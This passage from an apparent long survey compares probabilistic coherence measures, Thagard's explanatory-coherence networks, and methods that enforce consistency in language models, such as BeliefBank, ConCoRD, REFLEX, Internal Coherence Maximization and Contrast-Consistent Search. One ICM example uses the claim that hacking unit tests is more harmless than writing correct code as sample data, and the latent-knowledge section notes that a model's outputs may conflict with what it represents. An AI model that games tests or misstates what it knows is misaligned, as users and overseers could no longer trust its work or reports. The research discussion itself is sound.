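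Shogenji's measure has a different problem with larger sets, because it doesn't depend on how the smaller groups within a set relate. Suppose one of ten equally likely suspects committed a robbery, and three witnesses each name three suspects. If the lists are 1-2-3, 1-2-4 and 1-3-4, any two of them share two names. If they are 1-2-3, 1-4-5 and 1-6-7, any two share only one. Shogenji's measure gives about 3.7 in both situations, since only suspect 1 appears on all three lists. Jonah Schupbach, who devised the case, takes the logarithm of Shogenji's ratio for every subset with two or more members, averages within each subset size and then averages across sizes. With base-10 logarithms, this gives 0.46 for the first set of lists and 0.31 for the second.

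### Three pairs of beliefs

Two propositions are enough to show where confidence enters. The figures below follow directly from the definitions.

| Pair | P(A) and P(B) | P(A and B) | Shogenji | Overlap | Roche | Douven and Meijs | Fitelson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, undecided | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated, confident | 0.95 | 0.9025 | 1 | 0.905 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
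| Supporting, undecided | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.667 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

All five measures give the supporting pair a higher score than the unrelated pair with the same credences. But overlap and Roche's measure score the confident unrelated pair highest, above beliefs that support each other. An agent could raise both scores by becoming more confident in all its beliefs, without connecting them to one another.

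For a pair of propositions, Roche's score equals the average credence plus Douven and Meijs's score. The supporting pair gets 0.5 from its credences and 0.3 from support, while the confident unrelated pair gets all of its 0.95 from its credences. The forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150% gets the maximum score of 1 on both Roche's measure and overlap for any two propositions he is certain of. Shogenji's measure also gives 1, but 1 is the neutral value on that measure.

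Overlap and Roche's measure are higher when credence is high, not whenever the agent is confident, since an agent can also be confident that a proposition is false. An agent with credence 0.95 in each of two unrelated propositions has credence 0.05 in each of their negations. If a researcher lists the negations instead, Roche's score falls from 0.95 to 0.05 and overlap falls from 0.905 to 0.026, although the agent is equally confident about them. However, a list of an agent's beliefs will normally contain propositions it accepts, and for those, higher credence means greater confidence.

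Shogenji's measure passes the test with unrelated beliefs but can score related ones too low when credences are high. The probability that both propositions are true cannot exceed the smaller of their two probabilities, so the score cannot exceed 1/max(P(A), P(B)). This ceiling is 2 when both credences are 0.5 but only 1.05 when both are 0.95. Two equivalent propositions at 0.95 therefore score less than the supporting pair's 1.6, although no two propositions could be more closely connected. Douven and Meijs's measure has a similar ceiling of 1 − p when both credences equal p.

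Dividing the rise in probability by the largest rise possible would remove the ceiling. A measure of support from Vincenzo Crupi and colleagues does this when B raises the probability of A, dividing P(A | B) − P(A) by 1 − P(A). Averaged over both directions, the measure gives 0 to unrelated propositions and 1 to equivalent ones at any credence between 0 and 1, and it gives 0.6 to the supporting pair. But when propositions are nearly certain, the largest rise possible is tiny, so small differences in credence can change the score greatly.

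Meijs gave the example of an island with 102 rabbits, of which 100 are grey with two ears, one is grey with one ear, and one is an albino with two ears. Crupi's and Fitelson's measures both give "this rabbit is grey" and "this rabbit has two ears" a score just below neutral. If the last two rabbits are instead one-eared albinos, the claims become equivalent and both scores jump to 1. Roche points out that a Fitelson score changes the same way even when all but two of ten million rabbits are grey with two ears.

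### The case for overlap and conditional probability

The two claims about the rabbits score 0.98 on the first island and 1 on the second by the overlap measure, and 0.99 and 1 by Roche's measure. This small difference seems sensible, since only two rabbits out of 102 change. It also follows from the idea that equivalent claims are as coherent as possible and incompatible claims are as incoherent as possible, which many philosophers find more basic than the idea that coherent claims raise one another's probabilities.

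Shogenji's measure conflicts with that idea. Suppose someone draws a card, and consider the claims that it is a heart and that it is red. In a standard deck, being a heart entails being red but not the reverse, and Shogenji's score is 2. In an altered deck where all 26 red cards are hearts, the claims are equivalent, but the score is still 2. Between the two decks, overlap rises from 0.5 to 1 and Roche's measure rises from 0.75 to 1.

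Some measures also give implausible scores when the claims are very improbable. In a case from Meijs, a murderer lives in a city of ten million people, of whom 1,059 are Japanese, 1,059 own a samurai sword, and only nine are Japanese and own one. Shogenji's measure gives the claims "the murderer is Japanese" and "the murderer owns a samurai sword" a score of 80. If the suspects are instead 100 people on one street, with ten Japanese people, ten sword owners and nine Japanese sword owners, the score is only 9. Most of us would say that the claims fit far better on the street. Roche's measure fits that judgment, with 0.008 for the city and 0.9 for the street, as does Douven and Meijs's, with 0.008 and 0.8. Fitelson's measure gives about 0.976 to both.

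Mark Siebel's pickpocket case is more contentious. Of ten equally likely murder suspects, eight have committed robbery, eight have picked pockets and six have done both. Siebel holds that "the murderer has committed robbery" and "the murderer has picked pockets" cohere because the groups overlap so much. The overlap measure gives 0.6 and Roche's measure 0.75, while Shogenji's gives 0.94, slightly below neutral. But if the two crimes were unrelated, we would expect 6.4 suspects to have committed both. The claims are likely to be true together only because each is likely on its own, as with the confident unrelated pair.

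Roche accepts this consequence. He argues that coherence cannot consist in raising probabilities, because two equivalent claims that are already certain cannot raise each other's probability. This is a good argument against treating certain, equivalent claims as neutral. It is a weaker argument for scoring unrelated claims with probability 0.95 almost as highly as equivalent ones, and Fitelson's measure scores equivalent claims highly without doing this.

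No definition can meet two natural requirements at once. The first is that independent propositions always get the same neutral score, and the second is that a pair scores higher whenever each proposition is more probable given the other. The two unrelated pairs in the table are both independent, so they should get the same score under the first requirement. But their conditional probabilities are 0.5 and 0.95, so the pair at 0.95 should score higher under the second.

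### What people judge to be coherent

In *Probabilistic coherence measures*, Koscholke and Jekel (2017) tested 18 measures against ordinary judgements. They recruited 57 people through the University of Göttingen and gave them ten cases from the philosophical literature, including Tweety, the rabbits, the samurai sword and the pickpockets. For most of the cases, participants chose which of two sets of propositions fitted together better, or said that they fitted equally well, and then rated each set on a slider from −100 to 100. The researchers excluded from the analysis one case about inconsistent testimony, for which most of the measures are undefined.

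Overlap, Meijs's refined overlap and Roche's measure each predicted about 60% of the choices, compared with 33% for guessing and 31% for the worst measure. For the slider ratings, the researchers fitted a regression to each measure, matching its neutral point to a rating of 0. Roche's measure fitted best, with a Bayes factor (a measure of how strongly the data favour one model over another) of 2 × 10¹¹ against the next best. Its predictions correlated at 0.84 with the average ratings of 20 sets. But when participants ranked five pairs of witness reports, 32% gave an order that matched none of the measures, even allowing for a swap between neighbouring positions.

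These results are good evidence that people's sense of "fitting together" is closer to conditional probability than to Shogenji's ratio. They don't establish whether that sense separates support from confidence, because participants never compared probable but unrelated claims with less probable claims that supported each other. The rabbit and pickpocket cases come closest, since incremental measures predict ratings near 0 for the first island and the pickpockets, while Roche's measure predicts clearly positive ones. But the analysis pools the cases and doesn't test these two separately. If participants did rate them highly, people may judge claims to fit together partly because the claims are probable, and a score designed to match those judgements will also be higher for probable claims.

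Shogenji's measure may also have done poorly in the regression for a reason unrelated to its central idea. The regression assumes a straight-line relation between scores and ratings, and a measure that gives 80 in one case and 3 in another will fit ratings from a bounded slider badly. Taking logarithms would help, but this comparison excluded Schupbach's logarithmic version because it was undefined in some of the cases.

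Koscholke and Jekel warn that philosophical argument may show that people's judgements need correcting. *Why Coherence Matters* calls it controversial to infer how people ought to judge from how they actually judge. It also notes that test cases usually involve only two or three propositions, because reliable intuitions about larger sets are hard to develop.

### Dividing the same information differently

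Ken Akiba criticised Shogenji's measure in 2000 using the example of a die roll. "The die comes up 2" entails both "it comes up 2 or 4" and "it comes up 2, 4 or 6". When one claim entails another, Shogenji's score is 1 divided by the probability of the broader claim, so the first pair scores 3 and the second scores 2. Akiba thought it implausible that the probability of the narrower claim should make no difference to the score.

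His more general objection was that the score depends on how someone divides up the information. Moretti and Akiba extended this objection to the other measures then available in *Probabilistic Measures of Coherence and the Problem of Belief Individuation* (2007). They proposed a principle of stability, under which an agent's beliefs should become more or less coherent only if the agent gains or gives up information. Purely logical reasoning should therefore leave the score unchanged.

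Tweety again provides a counterexample. "Bird", "ground-dweller" and "penguin" carry the same information as the two claims "bird and ground-dweller" and "penguin". The three-claim version scores 4 by Shogenji's measure, 0.01 by overlap and 0.51 by Roche's. The two-claim version scores 100, 1 and 1. (Moretti and Akiba give 0.08 for the first of these figures, but the definition yields 4.)

They also show that Shogenji's measure is incompatible with stability. If an agent's beliefs might all be true but need not be, the agent can replace them with either of two sets without adding or losing information. The first set contains the conjunction of all the original beliefs and one of those beliefs that is uncertain. It scores 1 divided by the probability of that uncertain belief, so it counts as coherent. The second set contains the same conjunction and a tautology, and its score of exactly 1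 counts as neutral. Stability requires all three sets to get the same verdict, so the original set would have to be both coherent and not coherent.

Bovens and Hartmann reply that how information is divided should matter. If few men are unmarried and few unmarried people are men, separate reports that a culprit is a man and that the culprit is unmarried are in tension, while a single report that the culprit is a bachelor involves no such tension. Shogenji similarly wants to distinguish beliefs by their sources, so that two independent measurements of a fossil's age can cohere in a way that one measurement and its logical consequence cannot.

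Moretti and Akiba answer that someone who hears "unmarried man" from one source can still split it into "man" and "unmarried". The scores can then change even though the content and the source stay the same. This seems right, and it means that each of these numbers can describe an agent's beliefs only relative to a particular list of propositions. This dependence matters less when a researcher compares two agents on the same list, although a different list might reverse their ranking.

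### Explanation and inconsistency

Siebel has also argued that no probabilistic measure can be adequate, because coherence depends on explanation and explanation does not reduce to probability. Roche allows that explanatory facts can matter indirectly by helping to determine the probabilities. For example, if a pulled muscle would explain a patient's symptoms better than a torn ligament, the symptoms may be more probable given the pulled muscle. But if two sets of beliefs could have identical probabilities while only one contained a good explanation, they would still receive the same score on every measure discussed here.

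Inconsistent beliefs raise a separate difficulty. Schippers and Siebel (2015), in *Inconsistency as a Touchstone for Coherence Measures*, observe that the debate has concentrated on consistent sets. Suppose that one of eight suspects is guilty and three witnesses name suspects 1 or 2, 2 or 3, and 1 or 3. Any two witnesses could both be right, but all three could not. If they instead name 1 or 2, 3 or 4, and 5 or 6, no two could both be right. Shogenji's measure and plain overlap give 0 to both sets of testimony, while Meijs's refined overlap gives 0.25 to the first and 0 to the second.

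One impossible belief can also sharply lower the score of a large system. Roche imagines Smith, who believes his tired mathematics professor's claim that 3⁸ is greater than 6,562 (it is 6,561). Even if Smith's other beliefs have a perfect score of 1, adding this one brings Roche's measure below 1/3, however many other beliefs there are. This happens because every comparison involving the impossible claim contributes 0, and adding a proposition more than triples the number of comparisons. Plain overlap falls to 0, and Shogenji's measure becomes undefined. Roche answers that justifying a belief requires coherence only among the beliefs relevant to it, so Smith's perceptual beliefs can remain justified.

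### A measure applied to itself

Oms (2020), in *A Remark on Probabilistic Measures of Coherence*, raises a problem for any theory that claims to decide correctly in every case whether a set of propositions is coherent. He assumes that adding a consequence of a set to that set never makes it less coherent, a weaker principle than stability. Consequences here include anything someone could work out from the set by calculation alone.

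Let T be the set of propositions that make up the theory, and assume that T is coherent. Let A be T together with the proposition "A is not coherent".

1. Suppose that A is coherent. T decides every case correctly, so "A is coherent" is a consequence of T. Adding it to A should not lower A's coherence, but it produces a set that contains a flat contradiction. So A is not coherent.
2. "A is not coherent" is therefore a consequence of T. But A is just T plus this proposition, so A must be at least as coherent as T.
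3. Since A is not coherent, T is not coherent either, which contradicts the assumption.

The argument resembles Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and Oms prefers to conclude, similarly, that no such theory can decide every case. He also considers barring propositions about coherence from the sets that the theory evaluates, denying that theories are sets of propositions, and giving up the principle about consequences. He thinks the last option is unpromising because the principle seems so reasonable.

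But two of the main measures, overlap and Roche's, already violate the principle. Both give two equivalent propositions, each with probability 0.5, a score of 1. Adding a tautology, which follows from anything, lowers the overlap score to 0.5 and Roche's to 0.875. Shogenji's measure satisfies the principle for logical consequences. Adding one leaves the numerator unchanged and multiplies the denominator by a probability, so the score can only rise or stay the same. Oms's argument is therefore a stronger objection to Shogenji's measure than to the other two. Even against Shogenji's measure, the argument depends on a set that describes its own coherence, and a researcher who scores beliefs about valves and pumps can avoid such sets.

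### Whether there is one thing to measure

Much of the disagreement would go away if "coherence" covered more than one property. Philosophers have distinguished agreement from striking agreement. Two witnesses who both say that the culprit lives in a certain large city agree, but two who identify the same resident agree strikingly. The overlap measure gives both pairs of reports the maximum score, while Shogenji's measure scores the more specific pair much higher. A pluralist would keep both kinds of measure and use them for different purposes.

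*Coherence, striking agreement, and reliability* (2014) disputes this conclusion and argues that only agreement is a genuine concept of coherence. It treats the specificity of the reports as a separate influence on how reliable the witnesses seem. This avoids confusing specificity with coherence, but the score still partly reflects confidence, because probable claims agree in this sense even when they are unrelated. Anyone who uses an agreement measure can address this by reporting, next to each score, the score that independent propositions with the same probabilities would get.

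## Finding the set of beliefs with the highest total coherence

Measures of mutual support rate a given list of propositions. Another approach starts with propositions that an agent might accept or reject, links those that bear on one another, and looks for the division into accepted and rejected propositions that best fits the links. Each division's score is a total over the links. Because the links need not come from probabilities, this approach can take explanation into account directly, which Siebel argued no probabilistic measure could do.

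### Explanatory coherence and ECHO

In *Explanatory coherence* (1989), the philosopher Paul Thagard proposed seven principles for deciding which propositions "cohere", or hold together, and which "incohere", or resist holding together. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, gives a revised list:

- Symmetry: if P coheres with Q, then Q coheres with P, and the same goes for incoherence.
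- Explanation: a hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains, and hypotheses that explain something together cohere with each other. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker these links are.
- Analogy: if analogous hypotheses explain analogous facts, the two hypotheses cohere and so do the two facts.
- Data priority: reports of observations have some acceptability of their own.
- Contradiction: contradictory propositions incohere.
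- Competition: two hypotheses that explain the same fact incohere, unless one helps to explain the other or they explain something together.
- Acceptability: how acceptable a proposition is depends on its coherence with the rest of the system, and a hypothesis that explains only a few of the relevant observations loses acceptability if many of the others remain unexplained.

The competition principle was a later addition. In its place, the original list, which Mills and Gutierrez (2016) summarise in *Paul Thagard Explanatory Coherence*, had a principle that derived the coherence of the whole system from its local links. The change matters because competing hypotheses can both be true. Thagard's example is the extinction of the dinosaurs, which some scientists attribute to a meteorite and others to a fall in sea level. On this theory, an agent who accepts both explanations loses coherence,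 even if its credences obey the probability axioms.

Thagard implemented the principles in a program called ECHO. Each proposition is a unit in a network, with an activation between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted). Two propositions have a positive link if they cohere and a negative link if they are incoherent with each other. A special evidence unit, whose activation is always 1, has a positive link to every observation.

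Suppose workers at a plant see a wet floor and a low reading on a pressure gauge. A burst pipe would explain both observations, while a faulty gauge would explain only the low reading. The two hypotheses compete, so the network has a negative link between them. It also has three positive links from hypotheses to observations and two from the evidence unit to the observations.

ECHO updates all the units at once, in cycles. The net input to unit j is the sum of its neighbours' activations, each multiplied by the weight of the link:

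netⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ(t).

The new activation is

- aⱼ(t)(1 − θ) + netⱼ(1 − aⱼ(t)) if the net input is positive;
- aⱼ(t)(1 − θ) + netⱼ(aⱼ(t) + 1) otherwise.

The decay rate θ pulls every activation towards 0, and the last factor keeps each one between −1 and 1. Thagard's defaults are 0.04 for positive links, −0.06 for negative links and 0.05 for decay.

With these settings, and every other unit starting at 0, the two observations reach an activation of 0.04 after one cycle. On the next cycle, the burst pipe reaches 0.0032 and the faulty gauge 0.0016. The burst pipe's activation is higher because it has links to both observations. As it rises, its negative link to the faulty gauge lowers the faulty gauge's activation. The network settles at about 0.55 for the wet floor, 0.52 for the low reading, 0.51 for the burst pipe and −0.17 for the faulty gauge. If the acceptance threshold is 0, ECHO accepts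 the first three and rejects the faulty gauge.

Such a network may never settle, because activation can keep circulating. But Thagard found that ECHO performed well in practice as long as the positive links were weak relative to the negative ones. He applied it to Lavoisier's case for oxygen, Darwin's case for evolution and several legal arguments, and the largest networks had more than 150 propositions.

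A programmer enters statements such as "H1 and H2 explain E1" into ECHO. The result depends on these entries, and ECHO does not check whether the explanations are any good. Thagard shows how to translate ECHO's inputs into a probabilistic network, but the translation also requires many conditional probabilities that perhaps nobody can supply.

### The weight of satisfied constraints

Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, separate the definition of coherence from the network that computes it. They start with a set of elements, some pairs of which have a positive or negative constraint between them, and each constraint has a weight. The agent puts every element into an accepted set A or a rejected set R. It satisfies a positive constraint by accepting both elements or rejecting both, and a negative constraint by accepting one and rejecting the other. The coherence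 of the division is

W = the sum of the weights of the satisfied constraints.

The coherence problem is to find the division with the highest W. In the plant example, suppose each positive constraint has a weight of 2 and the negative constraint has a weight of 3, the same proportions as ECHO's defaults. Suppose also that the evidence element is always accepted. The table gives W for six of the 16 possible divisions, including the best.

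| Accepted | Rejected | W |
|---|---|---|
| Burst pipe, wet floor, low reading | Faulty gauge | 11 |
| All four | None | 10 |
| Faulty gauge, wet floor, low reading | Burst pipe | 9 |
| Faulty gauge | Burst pipe, wet floor, low reading | 7 |
| None | All four | 6 |
| Wet floor, low reading | Burst pipe, faulty gauge | 4 |

The best division satisfies both links from the evidence element (4), both links from the burst pipe to the observations (4) and the competition between the hypotheses (3). It violates only the link between the faulty gauge and the low reading. If every constraint had the same weight, accepting all four propositions would score equally well.

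Without the evidence element, the divisions in the first and fourth rows would tie at 7, although one accepts exactly what the other rejects. In a network without privileged observations, swapping the accepted and rejected sets never changes which constraints are satisfied, so both divisions get the same score.

The bottom row shows a larger difference between W and logical consistency. An agent that accepts both observations but neither explanation scores 4, less than one that rejects everything. Yet the first agent may be right, since someone may have mopped the floor while the pressure really was low for another reason. It loses points for accepting the facts without the proposed explanations, and again for rejecting both competing hypotheses. Even hypotheses that contradict each other can both be false. If a tank is half full, for example, "the tank is full" and "the tank is empty" are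 both false. W therefore rewards an agent for accepting one of two rival hypotheses and rejecting the other, which a test of whether its beliefs satisfy the probability axioms would not do.

Finding the best division is difficult for large networks. With 100 elements there are about 1.27 × 10³⁰ divisions, far too many to check. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that the problem is NP-hard by relating it to MAX CUT, the problem of splitting a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest total weight. A coherence problem with only negative constraints is identical to MAX CUT.

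A greedy method approximates the best division by starting with a random one and repeatedly moving whichever element raises W most. Semidefinite programming, a more elaborate optimisation technique, produces a division whose expected total is guaranteed to be at least 0.878 times the best possible. In Thagard and Verbeurgt's tests, both methods gave the same results as the network method, except in how they broke ties.

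A simpler method accepts or rejects the elements one at a time and never reconsiders, so the result depends on the order. If the burst pipe comes right after the evidence element, nothing yet favors accepting it, and the method rejects it by default. The method then accepts the faulty gauge, rejects the wet floor, accepts the low reading and ends with a total of 9. Thagard and Verbeurgt suggest that people with limited attention and memory may reason somewhat like this. If they do, a low W may result from a poor search rather than a real conflict between the beliefs.

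### Harmony and the strength of acceptance

Researchers who use networks like ECHO have another total available, called harmony or goodness-of-fit:

H = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aᵢ aⱼ.

Harmony multiplies each link's weight by the activations of the elements it connects, so it depends on how strongly each element is accepted, whereas W depends only on which elements are accepted.

To see the effect, take the best division in the plant example without the evidence element. Suppose the accepted propositions have activation 0.4 and the faulty gauge has −0.4. Counting each link once, the two links from the burst pipe to the observations contribute 0.32 each, the link from the faulty gauge to the low reading contributes −0.32, and the competition contributes 0.48, because a negative weight multiplies activations of opposite sign. The total is 0.8. Doubling every activation raises it to 3.2, although the network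 accepts the same propositions and W remains 7. (The formula counts each link twice, which doubles both totals.)

This problem doesn't arise if every activation is 1 or −1. Harmony is then the weight of the satisfied constraints minus the weight of the violated ones, so it ranks divisions exactly as W does. The ranking can reverse at intermediate activations. Accepting all four propositions with activation 1 gives a harmony of 3, while the better division with activations of 0.5 and −0.5 gives 1.25. Harmony fails the test in the valve example because an agent can raise its score by holding worse-fitting beliefs more firmly.

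The activations also depend on settings such as the decay rate. Halving it in the full ECHO example raises the activation of the burst pipe from 0.51 to 0.77 and harmony from about 0.066 to 0.109, although the network still rejects only the faulty gauge. Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge that harmony is sensitive to the updating equations and consider it of limited use as a measure of coherence.

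They recommend using an element's activation to measure its acceptability, and they suggest the average activation of a group of elements, such as the hypotheses in Darwin's theory, as a rough coherence score for the group. They cite experiments in which activations correlated strongly with people's stated confidence about explanations and stereotypes. These results support ECHO as a model of human judgement, but they also suggest that average activation is closer to a confidence score than to a measure of how well the elements fit together.

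### Networks of different sizes

W grows with the size of the set, as does the sum of changes used to measure incoherence. Two separate copies of the plant example score 22, twice as much as one copy, although the beliefs within each copy fit together no better. Harmony also grows with the size of the network, and some researchers divide it by the number of elements or links.

Thagard and Verbeurgt offer two ratios as replacements for the raw total, W. W/W* divides it by the weight of all the constraints, and W/W_opt divides it by the highest total that any division can achieve. In the plant example, the best division scores 11/13, or 0.85, on the first ratio and 1 on the second. Accepting everything scores 0.77 and 0.91.

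The two ratios can differ even when an agent has chosen as well as possible. Suppose three hypotheses compete with one another, and the constraints between each pair have equal weight. An agent that accepts one hypothesis and rejects the other two satisfies two of the three constraints, because the two rejected hypotheses violate the constraint between them. No division satisfies more, so W/W_opt is 1, but W/W* is 0.67. W/W_opt is the fairer measure of how well the agent chose, because conflicts that no choice could remove do not lower it. It is also harder to compute, since it requires solving the NP-hard problem. W/W* is easy to compute, but a researcher can raise it by adding constraints that the agent already satisfies.

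### Repairing a language model's answers

Researchers have used similar totals to correct inconsistent answers from language models. *BeliefBank* (2021) describes a system that stores a model's answers and sends them to a constraint solver, which may reverse some of them to reduce conflicts with a set of logical rules while keeping as many of the original answers as possible. The system treats this as a weighted MaxSAT problem, in which the solver looks for the truth values that minimise the total weight of violated logical statements. This is equivalent to maximising the total weight of satisfied ones, as in Thagard and Verbeurgt's definition.

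The solver weights each answer by the model's confidence in it. If the model answers with confidence 0.9 that a poodle is a dog, the penalty for reversing that answer is 0.9 times a factor that the designers tune on separate data. Suppose the factor is 1, the model also answers with confidence 0.6 that a poodle is not an animal, and the penalty for violating the rule that dogs are animals is 1. The penalty is then 1 for leaving the contradiction, 0.9 for reversing the first answer and 0.6 for reversing the second, so the solver changes the second answer to say that a poodle is an animal. If the model had given its false answer with confidence 0.95, the solver would instead have changed the first answer to say that a poodle is not a dog. That would also make the answers consistent, but it would replace a true belief with a false one because the model was overconfident.

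If the factor were 2, reversing either answer would add a larger penalty than breaking the rule, so the solver would leave the contradiction in place. The remaining penalty is therefore a poor measure of coherence, since it depends on the model's confidence and the designers' settings as well as on the conflicts.

BeliefBank relied on rules supplied in advance. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022) introduces ConCoRD, which instead estimates how candidate answers relate, using a natural-language-inference model trained to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. ConCoRD then reranks the candidates by weighing these relations against the original model's probability for each answer. This improved performance on questions about text and images without further training the original model. The result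 now depends on both the original model's confidence in its answers and the inference model's confidence in its judgements about how they relate.

REFLEX, the system in *Language Models with Rationality* (2023), builds a graph of the beliefs and reasoning behind each possible answer, then applies a MaxSAT solver. One rule requires it to choose exactly one option in a multiple-choice question. On three test sets, consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points, to about 96%, while accuracy stayed roughly the same, between 75% and 80%. The system could also show users how each answer followed from its other beliefs.

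### Internal Coherence Maximization

Earlier systems used coherence only to correct a model's answers, but more recently researchers have used it to create training data. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). ICM starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training to follow instructions, and a set of claims, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B". It searches for a set of true-or-false labels for the claims that fit together according to the model, then trains the model on those labels.

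The score for a set D of labelled claims is

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D).

P(D) is the "mutual predictability" of the labels. For each claim, the model is given all the other claims with their labels and assigns a probability to that claim's label. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. I(D) counts logical conflicts, such as when two different answers to the same sum are both labelled true. The weight α, initially 50, sets the relative importance of the two terms.

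The published definition of I(D) contains a slip. It sums a function c over pairs of labels, and according to the text, c checks whether two labels are consistent. If c is 1 for consistent pairs, subtracting the sum penalises consistency. The score makes sense only if c is 1 for inconsistent pairs, but a procedure in the appendix chooses the label with the highest c, which requires the opposite meaning. The paper describes I(D) as a penalty for inconsistency, so the intention is clear.

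The search borrows from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck:

1. Label a few claims at random, typically eight, and resolve any conflicts between them.
2. Pick another claim, which may already have a label. Unlabelled claims with logical links to labelled ones have a greater chance of selection.
3. Give the claim whichever label the model finds more probable in light of the others.
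4. If the new label conflicts with an existing one, try the consistent combinations for that pair and keep the one with the highest U.
5. Keep the change if it raises U. If U changes by a negative amount Δ, keep the change with probability exp(Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls as the search proceeds.

With the published settings, T starts at 10, so the search accepts a drop of 5 in U about 61% of the time. After 6,000 steps, T is about 1 and the search accepts the same drop less than 1% of the time. Because the search resolves conflicts before it compares scores, it can keep a correct label even when that label contradicts several wrong ones. In the experiments, the search needed an average of two to four steps per label.

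The table shows test accuracy after training Meta's Llama models on different labels. The reference labels are the benchmarks' own answers, except for Alpaca, where they come from individual human annotators.

| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Recognising true answers (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the better response (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% |
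| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% |

These are strong results for a method that uses no correct labels. Human annotators scored only 60% on the blog posts. A method that trains a probe on the model's internal states with a consistency loss reached 67%, 63% and 53% on the first three tasks. Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding.

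ICM's coherent labels were also better for training than equally accurate labels with random errors. Wen and colleagues suspect that this is because ICM's labels match the model's understanding of the task more closely. If so, ICM finds a concept that the model already has, whether or not it is the one the researchers want. They tested this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because mentioning the sun was not part of the model's idea of a good poem.

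The method can also fail by giving every claim the same label. A long run of "true" labels makes the next "true" easy to predict, so mutual predictability is high even though the labels carry no information. Without the logical rules, this failure almost always happened on Alpaca but rarely on TruthfulQA. The rule for TruthfulQA and GSM8K, that two different answers can't both be true, still allows the method to label every answer false.

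### Agreement and confidence in the ICM score

Mutual predictability combines agreement between labels with the model's confidence in each label. This is easiest to see with two claims, A and B, that the model labels true. If its probabilities fit a single distribution, the score is

ln P(A | B) + ln P(B | A) = [ln P(A) + ln P(B)] + 2 ln S,

where ln is the natural logarithm and S is Shogenji's measure, P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)). The part in brackets depends only on how probable the model finds each label separately. The remaining part measures how far the labels support each other.

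The theoretical paper *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) relates ICM to other methods for improving models without outside labels, including debate between models. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, which is the probability that the pretrained model assigns to all of them together. For two labels, the logarithm of this probability is the same bracketed part plus ln S, so this score gives support half as much weight as ICM does. The next table applies both scores to the pairs from the earlier comparison of mutual-support measures.

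| Pair | P(A) and P(B) | P(A and B) | Confidence part | ln S | ICM | Joint likelihood (log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, undecided | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1.39 | 0 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| Unrelated, confident | 0.95 | 0.9025 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Supporting, undecided | 0.5 | 0.4 | −1.39 | 0.47 | −0.45 | −0.92 |

Like Roche's measure, both scores rank the confident unrelated pair above the pair that support each other. A model could therefore get a higher score than another simply because it assigned its labels higher probabilities. Adding labels can also lower the total but never raise it, because every logarithm is zero or negative. A hundred labels with a probability of 0.6 each total −51, while a thousand with a probability of 0.9 each total −105, so the less predictable set gets the higher score. Dividing by the number of labels would correct for size but not for confidence.

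This is less of a problem within an ICM search, which compares labels from one model. The model's separate judgements can even help to choose between two opposite labellings that are both consistent. In an example from Wen and colleagues, the claims are "lying is more harmless than honesty", "hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code", and the reverse of each. Labelling the two reversed claims true and the other two false is consistent, but so is the opposite. ICM relies on the model assigning a higher probability to one of these labellings, much as ECHO relies on its evidence unit.

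The experiments suggest that agreement between labels also contributed much of the final accuracy. Without any labelled examples, the Llama models were right about 60% of the time on TruthfulQA, 50% on Alpaca and 48% on GSM8K, so their separate judgements alone cannot explain that accuracy. Starting the search with entirely wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately on TruthfulQA, which suggests that later labels can correct earlier ones.

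To score agreement alone, one could subtract the log-probability that the model gives each label without seeing the others. Both unrelated pairs would then score 0, and the supporting pair would score 0.94. This would not prevent the collapse into a single label, because a long run of "true" makes the model more likely to predict "true".

The version of ICM used for the Claude assistant relies more directly on confidence. To handle more data, it divides the claims into groups, trains a copy of the model on all but one group, and uses that copy to relabel the remaining group. When logically linked labels conflict, it keeps the one the model is most confident about and changes the others to match. If the model gives probability 0.80 to "A is better than B" and 0.85 to "B is better than A", this version keeps the second claim without comparing total scores as the original search would. A single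 overconfident mistake can therefore reverse several correct labels.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* defends joint likelihood as a form of regularisation, a preference that keeps a flexible model from fitting a few labelled examples too closely. In information theory, behaviour that has a high probability under a model has a short description, so maximising coherence means choosing the behaviour with the shortest description. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best available standard for measuring description length, because it is the closest practical approximation to the process that generated the data. This standard would favour familiar concepts such as truth and helpfulness over an arbitrary preference for poems about the sun. It would also favour any widespread error that the model had learned to predict.

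## Probes trained for consistency and confidence together

Internal Coherence Maximization uses the probabilities that a model gives to labels in its output. An older method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), trains a small classifier on the model's internal activations. Training minimises a loss that adds a penalty for incoherence to a penalty for indecision, so the CCS loss is a coherence score that also rewards confidence.

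### From a question to an answer

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to find out whether they carry some piece of information, such as whether a sentence is true. Training usually requires examples with known answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that needs none, because a model may represent facts that people cannot check, or output text that conflicts with what it represents. The method has four steps.

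1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair, and exactly one of them is true.
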